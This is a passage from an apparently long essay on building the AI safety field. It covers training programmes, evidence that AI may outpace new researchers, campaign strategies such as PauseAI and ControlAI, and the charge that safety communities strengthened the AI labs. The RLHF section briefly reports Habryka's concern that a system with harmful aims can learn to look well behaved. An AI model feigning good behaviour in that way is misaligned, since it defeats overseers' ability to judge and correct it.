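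At Harvard, Kaufman joined a reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team. He thought the people were "extremely cool" and made most of his close friends there. As language models kept improving, he came to see the problem as urgent. He says that without the club he would probably have been more depressed and confused about what to do. A group like this selects for students who attend a university that has one and who like the other members.

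People elsewhere can take an online course such as BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, which is free and takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) In each of the five parts, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours on a video call with about eight others and a facilitator. They discuss how fast AI may develop, what could go wrong and what people could do about it. BlueDot tells applicants that it doesn't care about their CVs and wants drive and "a bias toward action". Students can also get the material through a local group, since Landes (2026), in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, told organisers they could largely use the curricula without permission.

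Kaufman next went to a retreat for the Harvard group and its MIT counterpart. He talked to Shlegeris in a hot tub there, and thinks he would probably not have his present job without that conversation. Retreats favour people whom organisers have already noticed and people who find it easy to talk to strangers. The grantmaker suspects that meeting others at the same career stage makes people seriously consider a change they had thought about only in the abstract. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos for 80,000 Hours, went to a 2022 workshop called Icecone and found the resources spent on each participant "kind of absurd". He took the spending as a sign that it was worthwhile for him in particular to think about AI risk.

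After the retreat, Kaufman applied directly to MATS. Many people need more technical skill first, which ARENA provides. Its London course in May and June 2026 began with an optional week on neural networks. Participants then spent a week each on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and evaluations (testing what a model can and will do), and finished with a project. They programmed in pairs, and an algorithm used their daily feedback to find them partners they worked well with.

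ARENA received 571 applications and started with 27 participants. It used a coding test and interviews to assess technical ability, especially in Python. It also tried to select people who would go into safety rather than ordinary AI development, since the same skills are useful in both. Six of the 26 who finished had full-time safety jobs waiting, but they had secured them before the course started, so ARENA may have made them better at the work but did not get them hired. On average, participants thought they would have needed about ten weeks to learn the five weeks of material on their own.

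People who have the skills but have never done research can try it through SPAR, a remote programme run by the field-building organisation Kairos. Each participant joins a mentor's project for three months, though some mentors want particular skills. The work typically takes 5 to 20 hours a week, so students and people with jobs can take part. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, up from 80 the previous autumn, when it had 309 participants in 55 countries. The format favours people who can keep a project going in their spare time without much supervision.

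MATS is a full-time programme. Fellows in the autumn 2026 cohort spend ten weeks in Berkeley or London with a mentor and a research manager, and receive $5,000 a month, housing, meals and $8,000 a month for computing. Depending on the mentor, applicants may have to complete interviews, coding assessments, work tests or writing samples. Most fellows settle on a project with their mentor in the first weeks. *Applying to MATS*, a guide for candidates, describes two milestones: a research plan and then a poster at a symposium. More than 80% of fellows get an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS selects for people who already show enough research promise for a particular mentor to want them, and who can leave their other commitments.

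Kaufman enjoyed his MATS placement at Redwood so much that he took time off from Harvard, and he has worked at Redwood since. In his talk *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that new researchers need publications and fast coding to get jobs. A placement can give them both, and it lets the employer watch them work for weeks, which reveals far more than an interview.

Each stage helps people get into the next. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as completing a BlueDot course or going to a university group's events. This saves later programmes from judging complete strangers, but people who missed the early stages start behind. The sequence also makes credit hard to divide. Kaufman names the student group, the retreat and the internship as important, and perhaps he needed all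 of them. If three programmes each count his career as one they caused, they will report three careers when the field has gained one person.

### Whether AI will overtake the recruits

AI systems are getting better at research while the recruits are still learning. A commenter on the grantmaker's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who began seriously studying AI safety in the next year would never catch up with the best AI systems in research ability, which the commenter called being below "intelligence escape velocity". The commenter expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028 and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

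In the model, this objection reduces h, the number of useful years. If AI overtakes the four recruits six months after they finish training, h is 0.5, and even the favourable case yields only 0.7 of a year. The organiser would have done their own research before that point, so fast progress favours doing the work now over training others to do it later.

The grantmaker replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work less than a year after getting involved, so most capacity-building still looks very good even if little time remains. The grantmaker accepted that the objection had some force for high-school students, though another commenter said some of them also took less than a year. But these are impressions from people who run or fund programmes, and they hear more from people who started quickly than from those who dropped out.

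Another reply was that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that most comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and how to reduce the risk. The first commenter agreed that the objection applied much less to policy and communications, but pointed out that newcomers who can't help with research will struggle to find mentors, because mentors would gain nothing from working with them. This is a problem for SPAR and MATS, where mentors participate partly to get help with their own research.

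*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has since provided evidence for the objection. It tested how well AI systems choose experiments, using eight AI research tasks such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. A model or a human expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same AI coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Models and experts could each use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

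Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 40. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. The best models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A student who spends a year learning to design such experiments may therefore be acquiring a skill that AI already has. The same concern applies at least as strongly to the fast coding on Kidd's list and to some of what ARENA teaches.

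However, Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone the problem and a quick, reliable way to score each attempt, and real research often has neither. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found no truly new component in any of them, or in any of the human experts' submissions.

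AI has done worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *TASTE* estimated that other human researchers would agree 77% of the time. The study used only 92 pairs, and stronger models have appeared since it came out in August. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers went on to publish. On average, the agents anticipated the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the human community did. But an idea can be good even if nobody has published it, so this test partly measures how closely AI resembles human researchers.

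People thus seem to keep an advantage in choosing problems, but this doesn't help newcomers much, because the researchers in the *TASTE* comparison were experienced and judgement about which problems matter is probably among the slowest research skills to learn. The objection is strongest against long training for junior researchers. It is weaker against programmes that bring in experienced people quickly, or that prepare people to advise governments and run organisations.

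### Whether student groups suit a field with few jobs

When effective altruism groups at universities began turning towards AI, some people in the movement argued that organisers should recruit instead of spending their time building a community. They said that a club works best when most of its members can do the thing it is about, and that few students who join an AI safety group will ever get a job in AI safety. They wanted organisers to look for students who might qualify for those jobs and send them to existing courses and workshops. Defenders of the groups replied that general AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are also hard to get, and that students are more likely to stay involved in something local.

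The objection has since become more serious. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, but only around 300 fellows for other kinds of work. 80,000 Hours counted just over a thousand full-time workers in the whole field in 2025. Some people do more than one fellowship, and some fellowships are part-time, but the field would still have to grow extremely fast to employ the rest.

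The model also changes when jobs are scarce. If an organisation would have filled a post anyway, a recruit who gets it adds only the difference between their work and the runner-up's. Suppose the runner-up's work would have been worth 0.6 of the organiser's. Then q in the favourable case falls from 0.7 to 0.1, and the gain falls from 7 to 1.

80,000 Hours argues that the gap between the best and second-best candidate is often large, and that organisations sometimes struggle to fill a post despite receiving hundreds of applications. Some recruits also create jobs. MATS says its former fellows have founded more than 30 initiatives, including Apollo Research.

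Both answers depend on recruiting the right people, and universities may be the wrong place to find some of them. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* identifies a shortage of generalists, such as programme managers, founders and chiefs of staff. It argues that ambitious junior people choose research fellowships, even when research doesn't suit them, because no comparable route leads into the other jobs. Several participants in the discussions behind *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought that a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles in weeks, while the judgement and contacts that senior roles require take years to build. Undergraduates have not had time to build them. The evidence on hiring is patchy, however. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of work published by April 2026, found only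 outdated or unreliable sources on many questions.

Running a student group teaches some of the missing skills. Kidd co-organised the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland during his physics PhD, and says it gave him experience in project management and field-building. But most people who have gone through Pathfinder, Kairos's fellowship for organisers of university AI safety groups, have so far pursued research roles. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and field-builders, which gives these organisers an alternative to research roles.

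A student group can also limit how much its members risk for the chance of a job. A student who spends a few evenings in a reading group and then becomes a civil engineer has lost very little, but one who turns down other careers to prepare for research may lose several years. A rejection is a good time to discuss this risk. According to one commenter on the grantmaker's post, Kairos has tried to word its decision emails to prompt applicants whose strengths may lie elsewhere to consider other options, without discouraging good candidates who might read too much into a single rejection.

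## How wide to recruit: a small network or a public movement

Student groups, courses and fellowships are ways to find people who might work in AI safety. Some rationalists think this approach is too broad and would focus on a few exceptional people instead. Others in the field think it is too narrow. They would rather change how machine-learning researchers, academics and officials do their existing jobs, or make their case to voters, most of whom will never work on AI.

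### A few people, chosen carefully

One reason to stay small is that ideas lose accuracy as they spread. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, gave this as the reason the Centre for Effective Altruism had grown wary of the mass media. A message whispered from person to person, as in the game Telephone, gets garbled, while a forwarded email hardly changes. Vaughan thought effective altruism had a slightly different problem, since audiences heard the message without the detail. For example, supporters had set out the idea of earning to give in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis, which covered such questions as who would take the banking job otherwise. Headline writers turned it into "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

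Vaughan judged a channel by how many ideas it can carry, how deeply it can cover them, how much feedback the speaker gets, and whether people in that setting are likely to change their minds. A political argument on Twitter does badly on all four. A long private conversation and a multi-day conference both do well.

The loss matters more if first impressions last. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt distinguished how much people know about a movement from how favourably they feel towards it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 people would support AI safety if they first met it in a careful conversation, but only 100 would if they first met it in a headline about killer robots. A campaign that shows all 1,000 the headline gains 100 supporters now but may permanently lose the other 900. This conclusion fails if people readily give an idea a second hearing.

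Vaughan later added that some misunderstandings do less harm than others. Someone with a crude idea of effective giving may still donate to a good charity, but someone who remembers only that AI will be immensely powerful may decide to build it. But communicating an idea accurately doesn't guarantee a good result. Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, learned about earning to give from MacAskill in person as a student at MIT.

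Two rationalists gave another reason to stay small in a conversation that an effective altruist wrote up around 2019. They argued that most of the progress in AI safety had come from a few writers and private contacts. They said Yudkowsky had influenced Bostrom's *Superintelligence* more than effective altruism had, and that neither man wrote for a casual audience. In their account, Slate Star Codex had won praise from leading intellectuals even though Alexander had tried to limit the growth of its community, and CFAR had helped shape one of the founders of the Future of Life Institute, whose Asilomar conference started a wave of research.

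*Superintelligence* only partly supports the case for a small network. Its ideas came from a handful of people, but the book had its effect by reaching people outside that group, including Elon Musk and Bill Gates, who publicly recommended it.

The story of the institute has a similar weakness. Max Tegmark, one of its founders, called CFAR instrumental in its birth. But the 2017 Asilomar conference and the one that won Musk's support two years earlier both brought together well-known academics and company leaders, so they were outreach to a profession. In both stories, a small group produced something that worked because it then spread well beyond the group. The rationalists also chose their examples after the fact, and nobody has counted the small, brilliant groups that achieved nothing.

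Their remaining example was Open Philanthropy's recent research hires. They said that about half were CFAR mentors or alumni and that none had come through 80,000 Hours. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism doubted this, and estimated that Open Philanthropy had written to 300 or 400 people through effective altruist networks. Two of the new researchers had belonged to the same student giving group. Both sides may have been counting the same people, since someone can join a student group and later attend a CFAR workshop.

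The rationalists also asked whether a small team of elite researchers or a much larger group of science enthusiasts would be more likely to build a nuclear bomb. The comparison is awkward because the Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, but the rationalists were talking about the physicists, who were a small share of that workforce.

They also worried that growth damages a group's honesty. A movement that wants to grow has to protect its reputation, they argued, so it courts prominent people who may not think carefully and avoids careful thinkers who are unpopular. Once it has money, it attracts people who want the money. The Centre's employee replied that rationalists care about reputation too, and asked for examples of good ideas that effective altruists had ignored because of who held them. Another commenter called this request a dodge, because answering would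 mean publicly naming people as low-status.

A small network recruits fewer people and loses the chance to find able ones whom its members would never meet. Outsiders also have little reason to trust it. Its defenders accept having fewer recruits because they think very few people can contribute to the research.

### The people already in the job

Most people who build or regulate AI may not need to join a network or a movement. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, points out that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because to them that is just building bridges. If machine-learning researchers thought of safety this way, thousands of them could work on it without changing careers or accepting any philosophical view about future generations. They would also bring technical knowledge that takes a philosophy student years to acquire.

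The arguments that persuaded the rationalists do not always persuade machine-learning researchers. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a 2022 survey, asked them how much they liked and agreed with various readings, and how informative the readings were. They preferred a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, on how AI systems change in kind as they grow. Pieces by Russell and two other AI researchers, Sam Bowman and John Schulman, also did fairly well. The researchers tended not to like the readings by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy and were well known inside the two communities. Organisers who choose readings accordingly will get a better reception, but may leave out the arguments that convinced the organisers themselves that the danger was existential.

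Talking to researchers individually is one way to keep those arguments in. Vael Gates, a former Stanford postdoc, founded the nonprofit Arkose to do this. In 2024 Gates advertised a job, paying $75,000 to $95,000, for a specialist to hold calls with professors, PhD students and people in industry who were interested in safety research. Such calls are close to Vaughan's ideal channel, but one specialist can hold only a limited number of them.

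Conferences reach more people at once. The Curve, which began at Lighthaven in 2024, invites officials, journalists, people who fear an AI catastrophe, and people who think such fears hold back a useful technology. The two camps have a weekend to find out what their opponents believe. Those who attend are probably the more curious members of each camp, so friendly conversations there don't show that the camps as a whole are moving closer.

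In universities, the aim is to create academic posts and make safety part of ordinary teaching and research. A professor can train students for decades, and a result in a respected journal reaches people who would ignore a forum post. But this approach is slow. A doctoral student who changes topic today may need four or five years to finish, which is a long time if AI keeps improving at its present rate.

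Governments can hire experts more quickly, but those experts may lack the power to act on what they know. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, but Google DeepMind did not let it examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. In August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI organised an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, that criticised the company for breaking its safety commitments. A few months later the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, though the company could have had other reasons.

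Employees of AI companies have run into a similar limit. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the workers asked the US government to help build a plan to slow AI down. Concern about AI is no longer confined to a few Berkeley organisations. But these workers are among the people best placed to make safety an ordinary part of the job, and they still thought they needed the government's help.

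### Why MIRI turned to the public

Until 2023 MIRI was the clearest case of a small network. In January 2024 it announced a change of priorities. Its leaders had concluded that further AI development would by default lead to human extinction, and they no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. MIRI continued some of that research, but put more effort into seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems much better.

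This changed how many people MIRI had to persuade. A dozen brilliant researchers could in principle solve a technical problem while everyone else ignored them, but they would need much wider support to get several governments to restrain some of the world's richest companies. Much of the dispute about how widely to recruit is therefore about whether technical research or government restraint is more likely to work.

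Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, people will lose control of it and die. They wanted to reach politicians and ordinary readers and make it possible for them to discuss a worldwide halt seriously. The title is much less guarded than the Sequences, with their careful percentages, and readers who put the chance of disaster at 10% may reject the whole case because it sounds so certain. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they mean the title literally, so a more cautious one would misreport their view.

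### PauseAI and ControlAI

PauseAI wants governments to pause development of the most advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found it in Utrecht in May 2023. It grew through weekly calls and a Discord server. An experienced organiser helps a volunteer start a local group, and that volunteer then trains others. PauseAI's leaders prefer this to advertising because people mostly take up a demanding cause after somebody they trust has. By mid-2026 PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. It had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023, which is less than 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025 alone.

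ControlAI, a nonprofit based in Britain, concentrates on lawmakers. Its staff contact them without an introduction, brief them on the risk of extinction and ask them to support its campaign in public. It also gives the public simple tools for writing to their representatives. ControlAI (2026) calls awareness the first step, because governments will not take on the burden of stopping superintelligence unless they understand why they should.

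The table shows the two organisations' reach in 2026. The November attendance figure comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), and the other figures come from the organisations or people who work with them.

| Organisation | What the figure counts | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK | Volunteers giving over three hours a month behind the scenes | About 20 | June 2026 |
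| PauseAI UK | Volunteers who fairly reliably turn up when asked | About 100 | June 2026 |
| PauseAI UK and others | People at a march in London | About 300 | February 2026 |
| PauseAI | People at a rally for a moratorium | About 1,000 | November 2026 |
| ControlAI | Lawmakers briefed, all countries | 279 | March 2026 |
| ControlAI | UK lawmakers who had signed its statement | 125 | May 2026 |
| ControlAI | People on its mailing list | Over 200,000 | May 2026 |

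Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, expects advances in AI to drive much of the group's recruitment. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, published in June 2026, he reasons that as AI improves, more people will become worried, look for something to do and find PauseAI, because its name states its demand. Events in September seemed to support his prediction. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of human extinction. Miller recalled that only two people had come to the group's first protest in 2023.

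Signing up takes much less effort than marching. Even if everyone at the November rally had signed up during that surge, they would have made up at most about 5% of it. The rally was still larger than Miller's published trend implied. Attendance doubling every seven months from 300 in February would have reached about 730 by November.

Miller hopes eventually for a march of a million people that would push the prime minister to open negotiations for a global pause. The filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, who supports PauseAI, questioned this in the comments. He put the chance that protests would keep doubling at 50%, the chance of a serious but survivable AI disaster at 10%, and the chance that the government would then respond at 10%, for a combined chance of 0.5%. Miller answered that a disaster would itself make a government response much more likely, and put the chance of such a disaster at 30%.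 If the government then had a 50% chance of responding, the combined chance would be 7.5%. The disagreement is mostly about events that PauseAI doesn't control, though the group can affect whether anyone is ready to organise a march when they happen.

ControlAI's results are easier to trace to particular methods. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) reports that about three staff held more than 160 meetings with British politicians in 16 months. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met staff went on to support it. British subscribers to the mailing list sent over 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The meetings produced roughly one signature for every two held. Although ControlAI wants to inform the whole public, it got most of its signatures through the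 kind of private conversation that Vaughan recommended.

The same study compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for speed. Its authors disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI does less well when only MPs are counted. About 46 of its 125 signatories are MPs, and the rest are peers or members of the devolved legislatures. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 MPs in about a year, but it started with a great advantage because 61% of the public already wanted a referendum.

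Signing may also commit politicians to less than ControlAI wants. It seeks a ban on superintelligence, but its British statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a politician could sign sincerely and still vote against a ban. Some supporters went further in March 2026, when a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let the government order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. By early May the Commons had not considered it.

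### What happens to the message

The September surge was a small example of Vaughan's point. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported an Anthropic researcher's warning of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. A day later, Foot wrote of a 10% chance by the end of the decade. If both meant the same warning, Foot's version omitted "greater than" and set the deadline about six years earlier.

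Campaigners who want large audiences also depend on other people's channels. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. One such video was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The title suggests a much easier problem than the one ControlAI describes to lawmakers, though few people would watch a lecture on the difficulties of alignment instead.

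Alliances can blur the message further. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, an American protest on 20 October 2026, lists as a partner Humans in Control, which Gates founded after moving from work with researchers to grassroots campaigning. It also lists National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. A nurse who fears that hospitals will replace staff with AI and a researcher who fears extinction can march together, but a law that protected nurses' jobs might do nothing to prevent extinction.

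PauseAI uses fears about jobs to introduce the larger subject of AI's dangers, which it presents as stages that people will reach as AI grows more powerful. Its local groups must accept a common charter, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name, but it has no such power over its allies or over PauseAI US, a separate organisation with different leaders. One reader of PauseAI's 2026 fundraising appeal refused to judge it without an account of what PauseAI US had done.

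Personal contact can repair some of the damage. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a PauseAI conference where the writer found the group's strategy, including its commitment to nonviolence, more reasonable than expected. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, writes that grassroots campaigning is arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety, and that groups short of money become too cautious to act. More money could pay for organisers and training to give new supporters more than a slogan.

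80,000 Hours, which built its reputation on advising a small number of ambitious graduates, now appeals to the public as well. Its November article, *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't yet consider it extremely important. If that is right, a public campaign needs to make people care more about something they already believe, more than it needs to explain a complicated argument. Voters can demand a slowdown without knowing how to enforce one, and PauseAI UK leaves treaty drafting to specialists such as MIRI.

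## The objection that recruiting strengthened the AI companies

PauseAI and MIRI want governments to restrain a handful of AI companies. Some rationalists and effective altruists think those companies would be weaker or would not exist if their own communities had recruited less. They argue that many talented people wanted to build very powerful AI because they heard it was coming soon and would decide humanity's future. Those people then took their skills and money to the companies.

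Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, raised this objection to his own work. In August 2021 Lightcone opened offices in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, which cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors. It closed them in March 2023. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace explained why in *Shutting down the Lightcone offices*, a set of internal messages they made public.

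Habryka had started out assuming that the communities were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so anything that helped them grow was good. He had doubted this before FTX collapsed, and the collapse made him doubt it more. He now believed that the communities had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had brought advanced AI closer. As far as he could see, learning about the danger had made people more excited about AI and keener to build it first, rather than more hesitant. He thought more time improved humanity's chances of survival, so anything that sped up AI did harm. Pace added that the main beneficiaries of Lightcone's help included OpenAI and Anthropic, which he did not think shared his principles.

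Habryka had noticed that people worried about AI were responsible for a very large share of the progress in it. He took this as a sign that the worry itself had sped up that progress. But he also suggested that the communities attract intelligent people who are open to strange ideas, and that such people might have been good at AI research whatever they had read. He also suspected that he disliked seeing his social world become more professional and was finding clever reasons to justify that dislike.

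His conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. One commenter, who had cut their estimate of the chance of disaster from 80% to between 1% and 10%, thought Habryka and Pace had had a massive, positive effect on AI.

Habryka made the charge more specific in a 2026 discussion of the grantmaker's case for capacity-building. He said that even counting the founding of the companies against such work, it was plausible but not obvious that it had done more harm than good. He argued that anyone who blames the communities for the companies should also credit them with a long public record of warnings about AI, which people now use to work out what to do. He expects some programmes to be extremely good and others extremely bad. In his view, the bad ones mostly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful themselves. The good ones put people in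 jobs that reward them for helping others understand the situation accurately.

### Founders and investors

The communities' links to the companies began at the 2010 Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute ran. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who were starting DeepMind, got to know Peter Thiel there. Thiel, a donor to the institute, became DeepMind's first major investor, and Jaan Tallinn also invested early. Legg and Hassabis had met at University College London and already wanted to build general AI, but the community gave them access to rich people who took the idea seriously when few investors did.

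Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015, wanting a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind. Sam Altman, another founder, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in advanced AI, helped DeepMind raise money and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky wanted OpenAI shut down, so Altman may have been taunting him, but other accounts support the claim about DeepMind. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence how the company handled safety, but the money also supported the company.

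Anthropic has the closest ties to these communities. Its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021, and Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million. Goertzel (2026) points out in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Dustin Moskovitz was another early investor. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic, roughly three times what FTX's Future Fund had awarded to charitable projects by that September.

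These cases are the best evidence for the objection, since one founder or early investor can matter more than hundreds of junior researchers. But none of these people came out of a training programme, and MATS, BlueDot Impact and most student AI safety groups did not exist when DeepMind and OpenAI started. The cases therefore count mainly against the early effort to spread the idea of powerful AI among the rich and ambitious. In the 2026 discussion, the grantmaker argued that so much outside money and interest now goes into AI that today's programmes can add little, whatever effect earlier ones had.

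### Safety methods that improved the products

Some researchers helped the companies by doing the safety work they had set out to do. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs from an AI system and choose the better one. Researchers use these choices to train a second model to predict which outputs people will prefer, then train the original system to produce outputs that this model scores highly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without having to define a good backflip mathematically.

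Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback to give AI systems aims that people find hard to specify. It also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train models to follow instructions, and people preferred one such model's answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way later that year.

Habryka guesses that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models, and so brought a lot of investment into AI and helped start a race between Microsoft and Google. He also thinks it usually makes the danger worse, because a system with harmful aims can learn to look well behaved, and people then take the problem less seriously. Christiano argued that RLHF had a smaller effect, because cheaper methods, such as training a model on good examples written by people, worked nearly as well at the time, and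 the companies would have adopted RLHF on their own as it became more valuable.

Christiano's reply is plausible for the method as a whole, since a company whose language model ignores instructions has a strong incentive to fix it, but it is less clear how long finding a fix would have taken. The same difficulty will come up with other safety research, because customers and safety researchers both want systems that do what people ask. Habryka adds that researchers benefit from the confusion, since they can present the same work as safety and as capabilities and get credit from both sides.

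### Graduates who join the companies

Many graduates of the training programmes work at AI companies, but not all of them do capabilities research. Neel Nanda went to Anthropic and then Google DeepMind to study what happens inside models. Gabriel Wu works on alignment at OpenAI, and in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* he says that several people had to persuade him to go there. The objection applies most strongly to graduates whose work makes the models more powerful.

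*MATS alumni impact analysis* covers people who finished the programme before the winter of 2023–24. By one breakdown of its results, 49% were working on alignment or on methods of controlling AI, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and only 1.4% were working on capabilities. Three alumni described their capabilities jobs. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, which does the initial training of models on vast amounts of data. Another did "alignment and pretraining" there, and the third was at a start-up programme, working on companies meant to improve AI safety. At least one of these jobs hardly fits the "capabilities" label. Likewise, some jobs that alumni call alignment may improve AI products.

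Later figures suggest that a higher share of alumni work in capabilities. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. In the 2026 discussion, someone from MATS said its long-run career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. If both figures describe the same people, about 10% of alumni do capabilities work and another 10% do something else. The share in capabilities may be higher because more alumni move into that work as their careers go on, or because the earlier survey missed people who had already done so.

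One person also looked at 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that about 30, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. This quick count relied on AI tools and personal judgement, and it did not separate capabilities researchers from people in roles such as policy or security. One reader asked for a breakdown by company and role.

All of these fellowships are selective, and most try to choose people who care about safety. Their participants' outcomes are therefore not evidence of what happens to the much larger number of people who read *Superintelligence*, spend a year around a local rationalist group and then apply for jobs.

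### The case of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, may be one of those people. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. According to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), he had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and had switched companies to find a more cautious approach.

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon accused both companies of putting the race against each other and foreign competitors ahead of safety. He wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But in an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He feared that it would, because companies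 under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their systems. He also thought that exaggerated fears of OpenAI and China sometimes helped Anthropic's staff justify pressing on.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger's agreement is stronger evidence about the state of Anthropic's safety work than Coxon's post, because he runs part of that work and Coxon had been at the company for four months.

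Reporters then looked into Coxon's past. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* cites a Wall Street Journal profile's finding that he spent his formative years in parts of London's rationalist subculture before moving to the United States. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) adds that he came across *Superintelligence* at school in Oxford.

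Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who rejects the communities' view of the danger, goes further. He concludes that Coxon already feared AI when he joined the industry, went in to change it from within, and timed his exit for the greatest effect. Goertzel writes that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics through technology, and that the college had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. He also repeats a report that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave Coxon a $20,159 scholarship in 2022, but concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip".

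Goertzel makes a fair case that the fear came first, but he has little evidence of a plan. A former colleague described Coxon to the Journal as a "normal researcher". Leaving also cost Coxon money, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

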